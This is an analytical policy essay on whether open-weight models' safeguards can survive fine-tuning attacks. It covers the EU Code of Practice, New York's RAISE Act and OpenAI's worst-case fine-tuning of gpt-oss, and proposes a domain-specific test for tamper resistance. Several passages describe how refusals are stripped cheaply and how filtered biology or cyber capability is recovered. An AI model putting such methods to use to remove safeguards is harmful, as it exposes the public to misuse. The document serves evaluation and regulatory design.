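
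Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere, which makes it harder to protect conduct while allowing adaptation. Suppose a security company fine-tunes Model X to write flawed programs for training exercises. The company's purpose is legitimate, and each example is just a piece of code. Blocking the fine-tuning would break the adaptability condition, so a safeguard would have to let the model learn to write the flaws without changing the rest of its behaviour. Adding more harmful requests to the simulated attacks wouldn't be enough to achieve this, because the company's data contains none.

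Making safe conduct survive well-meant fine-tuning looks more achievable. Qi and colleagues think safeguards that do this would be worth building even if a determined attacker could remove them, and BECON's results with few or no harmful examples are encouraging. But this is a much weaker standard than the whole-model requirement, which also covers deliberate attacks.

### A conflict of principle or of present methods

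A rule that requires a model to be both adaptable and durably safe can contradict itself, even with a limited attack budget, if its list of legitimate tasks is broad enough. For example, a team building a detector for hateful messages may want a model to write thousands of them as training data. The rule then requires that fine-tuning can make the model good at writing hateful messages, but it also requires the model's refusal to write them to survive fine-tuning. No future method could satisfy both requirements. A regulator would have to remove the team's work from the list of legitimate tasks or accept that this refusal won't last.

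No known theorem shows that safeguards must conflict with adaptability when the permitted and prohibited tasks don't overlap, as with drafting contracts and writing phishing emails. But the conflict is hard to avoid in practice because the two tasks use nearly the same abilities, and only the model's refusal to write phishing emails separates them. A defence has to block the very small internal change that switches refusals off, and every other change with the same effect, while still permitting the much larger changes that teach a model contract law.

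Hazardous knowledge differs from conduct because an attacker has to restore the knowledge the model lacks. Good virology data may be expensive, but examples of an assistant complying with requests are easy to write. Even if a safeguard on conduct withstood as much tampering as O'Brien and colleagues' filter, an attacker could overcome it with about $50 of computing and spend almost nothing on data.

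Present methods can be improved. TAR trained models against a narrow set of attacks, and Casper and colleagues suggest that a wider variety could make the protection generalise better. Developers could also run such training for much longer, or begin it during pretraining rather than afterwards. Researchers might study models that never saw the hazardous material and design training that reproduces their lack of knowledge, though this idea applies more naturally to knowledge than to conduct. Casper and colleagues also say there may be fundamental limits on what any method applied after pretraining can remove.

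Even a large improvement in tamper resistance might not prevent much misuse, because people share altered models, and thousands are already on Hugging Face. If removing Model X's refusals took an expert a month, everyone else could download the result in an afternoon once the expert published it. The attack budget for a widely wanted alteration therefore has to match the resources of the most capable person willing to share it, which are much greater than a typical scammer's. Fewer people would want to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses and share the result, but one person would be enough to make it available to others.

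With the methods known in 2026, a rule requiring a model's conduct to withstand deliberate attack would in practice stop developers from publishing the weights of any model above the rule's threshold. A legislature might want that result, but prohibiting the release of those weights would be more honest than requiring a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

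## How a requirement limited to one domain could be written and tested

A requirement limited to one domain is easier to meet than a rule covering all of a model's conduct, but a regulator would still have to define it precisely enough to test. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models comes closest to such a requirement. It calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks and treats each severe risk separately, but it does not specify how large an attack they must withstand. Laws in New York and California mostly require developers to describe their own safety policies. The best precedent for testing is OpenAI's attempt to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as it could in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity before releasing it.

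### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is one of these. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks.

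Developers who sign the Code agree to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and to consider how they release the model. For an open-weight model, the safeguards themselves therefore have to withstand such attacks.

The Code doesn't list the safeguards that must be this robust, but its procedure gives a good indication. For each risk, the developer defines measurable levels of capability and decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. The more that decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer has to test it. If the developer of Model X argued that the biological risk was acceptable because of a filter, it would have to attack the filter. That argument doesn't depend on whether the model refuses to write racist tirades, so the refusal apparently wouldn't have to survive such an attack.

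This is close to a domain-specific requirement, but the Code covers more than hazardous knowledge. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Manipulation and loss of control depend partly on how a model behaves, and filtering does little to change that. Signatories must also judge the overall risk and look for other severe risks, and the examples they must consider include child sexual abuse material. A regulator could use these clauses to demand more durable refusals. But a risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, which probably excludes a scam letter that any competent model could write.

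The Code requires evaluators to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, but it doesn't specify how much money, data or time those people have. It is more exact about theft of unpublished weights, where it defines an outside, non-state attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. It has no similar definition of someone who tampers with published weights. The Code also lists recalling a model among the responses to an unacceptable risk, but a recall doesn't work once people have downloaded the model.

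### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to describe how they set capability thresholds, apply mitigations based on the results, and review those mitigations before deploying a model.

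The developer chooses the thresholds and the mitigations, and its framework does not have to cover resistance to fine-tuning. The framework must cover the security of model weights, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* limits this to "unreleased model weights", so the requirement no longer applies once an open-weight model is released. A developer could apparently comply with either a domain-specific or a whole-model policy. It might even comply with refusals that anyone can remove, if it explained why it considered them adequate.

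California's SB 53 seems to leave the same gap. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from the California law. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* predicted that the amendments would largely align the two states' rules.

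An earlier version of the New York bill went further, requiring developers to implement safeguards against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the New York State Senate's copy. It also counted a failure of the controls that limit modification of a model as a possible safety incident. That wording would have been awkward for open-weight models, whose users are supposed to modify them.

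The amended law has a similar difficulty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as an unauthorised modification of the weights that results in death or injury. If a licence lets everyone modify a model, an attacker's fine-tuning may not count as unauthorised. But a death caused by a tampered model might still be reportable, because the law separately covers harm from a catastrophic risk.

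The law's definition of catastrophic risk also matters for models that read documents. According to the New York State Senate's text, it excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This exclusion might cover a filtered model that repeats a published paper, but it probably wouldn't cover an agent that combines forty papers into a workable plan, since nobody has published the plan. A developer also couldn't rely on the exclusion by pointing out that another open-weight model gives the same answer, so Thinking Machines' comparison of Inkling with existing models wouldn't be enough.

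Another bill would require a state office to adopt minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, according to the New York State Senate. If lawmakers pass it, those standards would be a good place to include a test of tamper resistance. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would go further than either state's framework requirements, but he hasn't specified what an open model would have to withstand.

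### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe separate training runs for biology and cyber. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the High threshold there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

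They imagined a skilled attacker with good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and at least $1 million for computing. That budget is at least 5,000 times the cost of one attack in *Deep Ignorance*. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The team first used reinforcement learning to remove the refusals, with a program that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general benchmarks.

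For biology, they continued training gpt-oss with a web browser and a large set of biology tasks. In some of these tasks, gpt-oss had to find errors that OpenAI's closed model o3 had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they gave gpt-oss a computer terminal and 264 puzzles from hacking contests.

The biology training improved the model's performance considerably. The trained version beat the human expert baseline on long written questions about creating biological threats, which the original had mostly refused to answer. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model.

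The cyber training had little effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up on promising approaches. The model didn't try its browser in 74% of attempts. The same attacker with the same budget gained much more in biology than in cyber, which supports testing each domain separately.

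According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used the results to assess whether an attacker could raise the model to High in either field, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach High. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

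OpenAI released the model even though its own staff had been able to remove its refusals, because the model's capability without them was still below the threshold in both fields. A domain-specific rule would work the same way. But the capability was already below the threshold before the test, so the result doesn't show that a developer can reduce a dangerous model's capability to a safe level and keep it there.

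It also provides little evidence about filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. A model can probably learn most of a subject from the half that remains. The attack also relied on reinforcement learning, which mainly improves how a model uses what it has already learned. Wallace and colleagues suggest that training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might raise the scores further. An evaluator testing a heavily filtered model should try that attack first.

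Later practice has been uneven. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could release a model that another would consider too dangerous. By then, Meta had published its newest open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Thinking Machines went further with Inkling in 2026. It tested versions without refusals and had an outside group, FAR.AI, probe the model for weapons and cyber capabilities. Its account of the release doesn't mention filtering the training data.

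### Which model should trigger the rule

Suppose the developer of Model X filters out the hazardous biology before first training the model. The only version that ever exists scores 60. Because the filtering keeps every test score below the 80 that would trigger the requirement, nobody has to check whether a week of fine-tuning would raise the score to 82.

This circularity arises when developers filter the training data, because they never build an unfiltered model for evaluators to test. It doesn't arise with refusal training, since evaluators can remove the refusals and measure the model's underlying capabilities.

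A regulator could require the developer to train an unfiltered reference model. This would measure exactly what the filter removed, but it could double the cost of training. It would also create the dangerous model the developer meant to avoid, and somebody could steal it. Training pairs of small models, one filtered and one not, would be cheaper. Small pairs are useful for checking a filter but a poor basis for a decision about a large model, because both the effect of filtering and the effort needed to recover what was filtered out have changed with model size.

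Evaluators can instead attack the model the developer wants to publish, and measure the result. This needs no second model, but the evaluators must be good at attacking.

For a domain-specific rule, attacking the released model seems clearly better. Testers would run the same attacks on every capable open-weight model in every hazard domain, and the developer could publish the model if its score stayed below the threshold afterward. The same test would apply to Model X, which was filtered, and Model Y, which lacks the hazardous knowledge without filtering. Many harmless models would need testing, so a regulator would want a quick first screen, perhaps based on general ability or training computation.

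Choosing which score triggers the rule is harder when the rule covers the whole model. If the trigger is the released model's score after attack, a developer with a good biology filter avoids having to protect every other safeguard, and the rule becomes domain-specific in practice. If the trigger is the unfiltered model's score, the developer has to make refusals about phishing tamper-resistant because of a model it never built. Someone who sees a high biology score as a sign of other, undiscovered dangers could defend this second trigger, but would still need a way to estimate the unfiltered model's score.

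### A draft of the test

The UK AI Security Institute's safeguards researchers consider careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model to be two of the most important techniques for open-weight models. A domain-specific rule would combine them, with the audit checking whether the data selection had worked. A regulator could write it roughly like this:

1. The regulator lists the harmful tasks that belong to each hazard domain, and the neighbouring tasks that don't.
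2. For each domain, it sets a threshold, a safety margin and an attack budget that covers computing, data and expertise.
3. Evaluators attack the model in several ways within the budget, repeat each attack with different random seeds and keep the highest score.
4. They give the attacked model search tools and the documents that a person with modest training could find within the budget.
5. They fine-tune fresh copies on legitimate work close to the hazard and measure those copies too.
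6. The model passes in that domain if every score is below the threshold by at least the margin.
7. The developer publishes the model's scores on the neighbouring tasks, before and after benign fine-tuning.
8. A pass applies to one domain and one version of the model.

The requirement should define the domain by tasks rather than documents, because the developer, not the regulator, chooses which documents to filter. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is a reasonable start. A model meets it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Evaluators need a specific, partly secret list of tasks that would amount to such help. In cyber, the list might include building a working exploit but exclude finding and repairing the flaw it uses, since defenders need those skills.

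Vague boundaries are a familiar problem in biology. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) criticise American research rules that have scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Their own proposal for classifying data uses the same phrase, but they would have an expert board turn it into lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. A rule about a model's capabilities would need the same kind of work.

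#### Recovery and danger

The threshold should decide whether a model passes, and recovery should be a separate measurement. If an unfiltered reference model exists, evaluators can calculate how much of the lost capability an attack restores:

> Recovery = (score after attack − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − filtered score)

For Model X, an attack that raises the score from 60 to 82 restores 88% of the loss:

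> (82 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.88

The filtered model still hasn't matched the unfiltered one, but it is over the threshold. A weaker model might score 55 without a filter and 40 with one. An attack that brings it back to 55 achieves complete recovery but leaves it 25 points below the threshold. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues restored for less than $80 might also be too weak to be dangerous. Their filter failed, but matching the unfiltered model doesn't show that either model was dangerous.

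An attacked model can also outperform its reference, because further training may teach it things the original developer didn't. Recovery can't replace the threshold, but it is still worth measuring because it shows how well a filter withstands attack, which helps a developer plan the next model.

The regulator must set the threshold using the same kind of test that produces the score. Almost every model scores higher when it has papers to read. If the regulator chose a threshold of 80 based on models that answered from memory, some models that pose little danger could fail when tested with papers.

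#### Running the attacks

Whatever the attack budget, evaluators can use the text that a developer filtered out of its training data as an unusually good attack dataset. They can fine-tune the model on this text in a secure facility. If the score stays below the threshold, evaluators don't have to guess how hard it would be for an attacker to find good data. If it doesn't, they can repeat the attack with a tenth or a hundredth of the documents to see how much data an attacker would need. The filtered-out text won't include hazardous papers that the filter missed or that were published later, so evaluators should add some from elsewhere.

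The test with supplied documents has a precedent in the testing of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained the biology version to browse because earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on such tests. They also blocked websites that contained answers to the test questions. A regulator's evaluators would also have to let the model read the scientific literature but not the answers.

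Evaluators might test fine-tuning on legitimate work by training Model X on a vaccine company's data, because permitted data closely related to the hazard restored some viral capability in the protein models.

#### Useful abilities and other domains

Scores on neighbouring tasks should probably be published without a pass mark. A required minimum could push a developer to weaken its filter, and a developer that removes too much biology will lose biology customers anyway. Publishing the scores would let customers compare models and let regulators see which filters are needlessly crude. The European code similarly encourages developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

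This is weaker than the adaptability condition, which compares the published model with the same model without safeguards. That comparison again requires an unfiltered reference model, and the developer's previous release or a similar open-weight model would have to stand in for it.

GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 illustrates why each new version needs testing in every domain, but some of the tests can be short. Under the European code, a developer can treat a new model as similarly safe for a particular risk if it scores no higher than an approved model on light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't add material risk. The benchmarks must cover general ability as well as the risk itself. This is sensible because a model that has become much better at planning may be more dangerous in biology even if it has learned no new biology.

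### Model X under three kinds of safeguard

The scores below are invented but follow the pattern in *Deep Ignorance*. The threshold is 80 in both fields and is assumed to suit tests with and without papers. One version of Model X has only refusal training, another has only a biology filter, and the third has the filter plus circuit breaking.

| | Refusal training | Filtering | Filtering and circuit breaking |
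|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no tampering, with papers | mostly refuses | 82 | 62 |
| Biology, fine-tuned, no papers | 85 | 72 | 70 |
| Biology, fine-tuned, with papers | 88 | 84 | 84 |
| Cyber, after attack | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Domain-specific requirement | fails | passes only if papers don't count | passes only if papers don't count |
| Whole-model: removal in every domain, with a cyber limit of 40 | fails | fails | fails |
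| Whole-model: durable conduct | fails | fails | fails |

Whether the two filtered versions pass depends on which documents are supplied. With a full set of relevant papers, both fail. A more realistic search within the attack budget might find only some of the papers and produce a score of 77, which would pass with a three-point margin but not a five-point one. Regulators would need to settle the documents and the margin before developers start training, because filtering again afterwards would be expensive.

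Circuit breaking is worth including because many people who download a model will never fine-tune it. But it can't turn a fail into a pass, because the rule is based on the highest score an attacker can get. An evaluator who tested fine-tuning and supplying papers only separately would get scores of 70 and 62 and wrongly approve the third version.

None of the three models meets the whole-model requirement in either form. Filtering more subjects could eventually achieve removal in every domain, but it would make the model somewhat worse at ordinary programming and chemistry. No available method would achieve durable conduct. A regulator who required durable conduct would therefore have to treat all three models alike, even though the filtered ones would be harder to misuse for biology.

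### When a model fails

A developer whose model fails the test can filter its training data more heavily and train again, or it can keep the weights private and offer more limited access. The tiered approach of Özcan and colleagues makes the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines describes possible stages: access for a limited group through the developer's servers, then monitored access for everyone, then hosted fine-tuning, and finally published weights. The order can vary, and a model doesn't have to reach the last stage. The company hasn't yet said what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. In a hazard domain, passing the test above could serve as that evidence.

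Delay is useful only if something improves in the meantime. In cybersecurity, defenders with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same model. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations first. Fewer quick repairs are available in biology. Six months of restricted access won't produce a vaccine against an unknown virus, though it may give evaluators time to find a capability they had missed.

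Hosted fine-tuning would let the law firm adapt Model X to its contracts without downloading the weights. Thinking Machines accepts that this permits more misuse than only answering questions through a server, but less than publishing the weights.

#### Controlling the data instead

Another way to make a filter last longer is to make the missing data harder to get. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if researchers adequately control the data needed for adversarial fine-tuning, there is less reason to worry about publishing models. They propose five levels of control for new data about pathogens:

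| Level | Examples of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Confirmed identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Approval of each use |
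| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with these properties enhanced | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. If they trained a model there on highly hazardous data, they couldn't take the weights away. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records, but not for training large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want public funding for the computers, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because scientists have waited months for access to genetic data under existing American rules. They would also lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak.

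The proposal fits specialised biological models better than chatbots because it covers sequences, structures and laboratory measurements, while much of what a filter would remove from Model X's training data is ordinary scientific prose. It also assumes that measurements of how viruses behave give a model dangerous abilities that sequences alone do not, which its proposers want tested. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will function.

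The biggest limitation is that the controls apply only to data scientists haven't created yet. The viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues used to restore their filtered models are mostly in public databases, and anyone can keep a copy, so data controls can't make a model that fails the test today pass it. They could keep the attacker's dataset from improving as quickly as the models do, which would make a filter that passes today more likely to still work in five years. Other countries would need similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is available in all of them.
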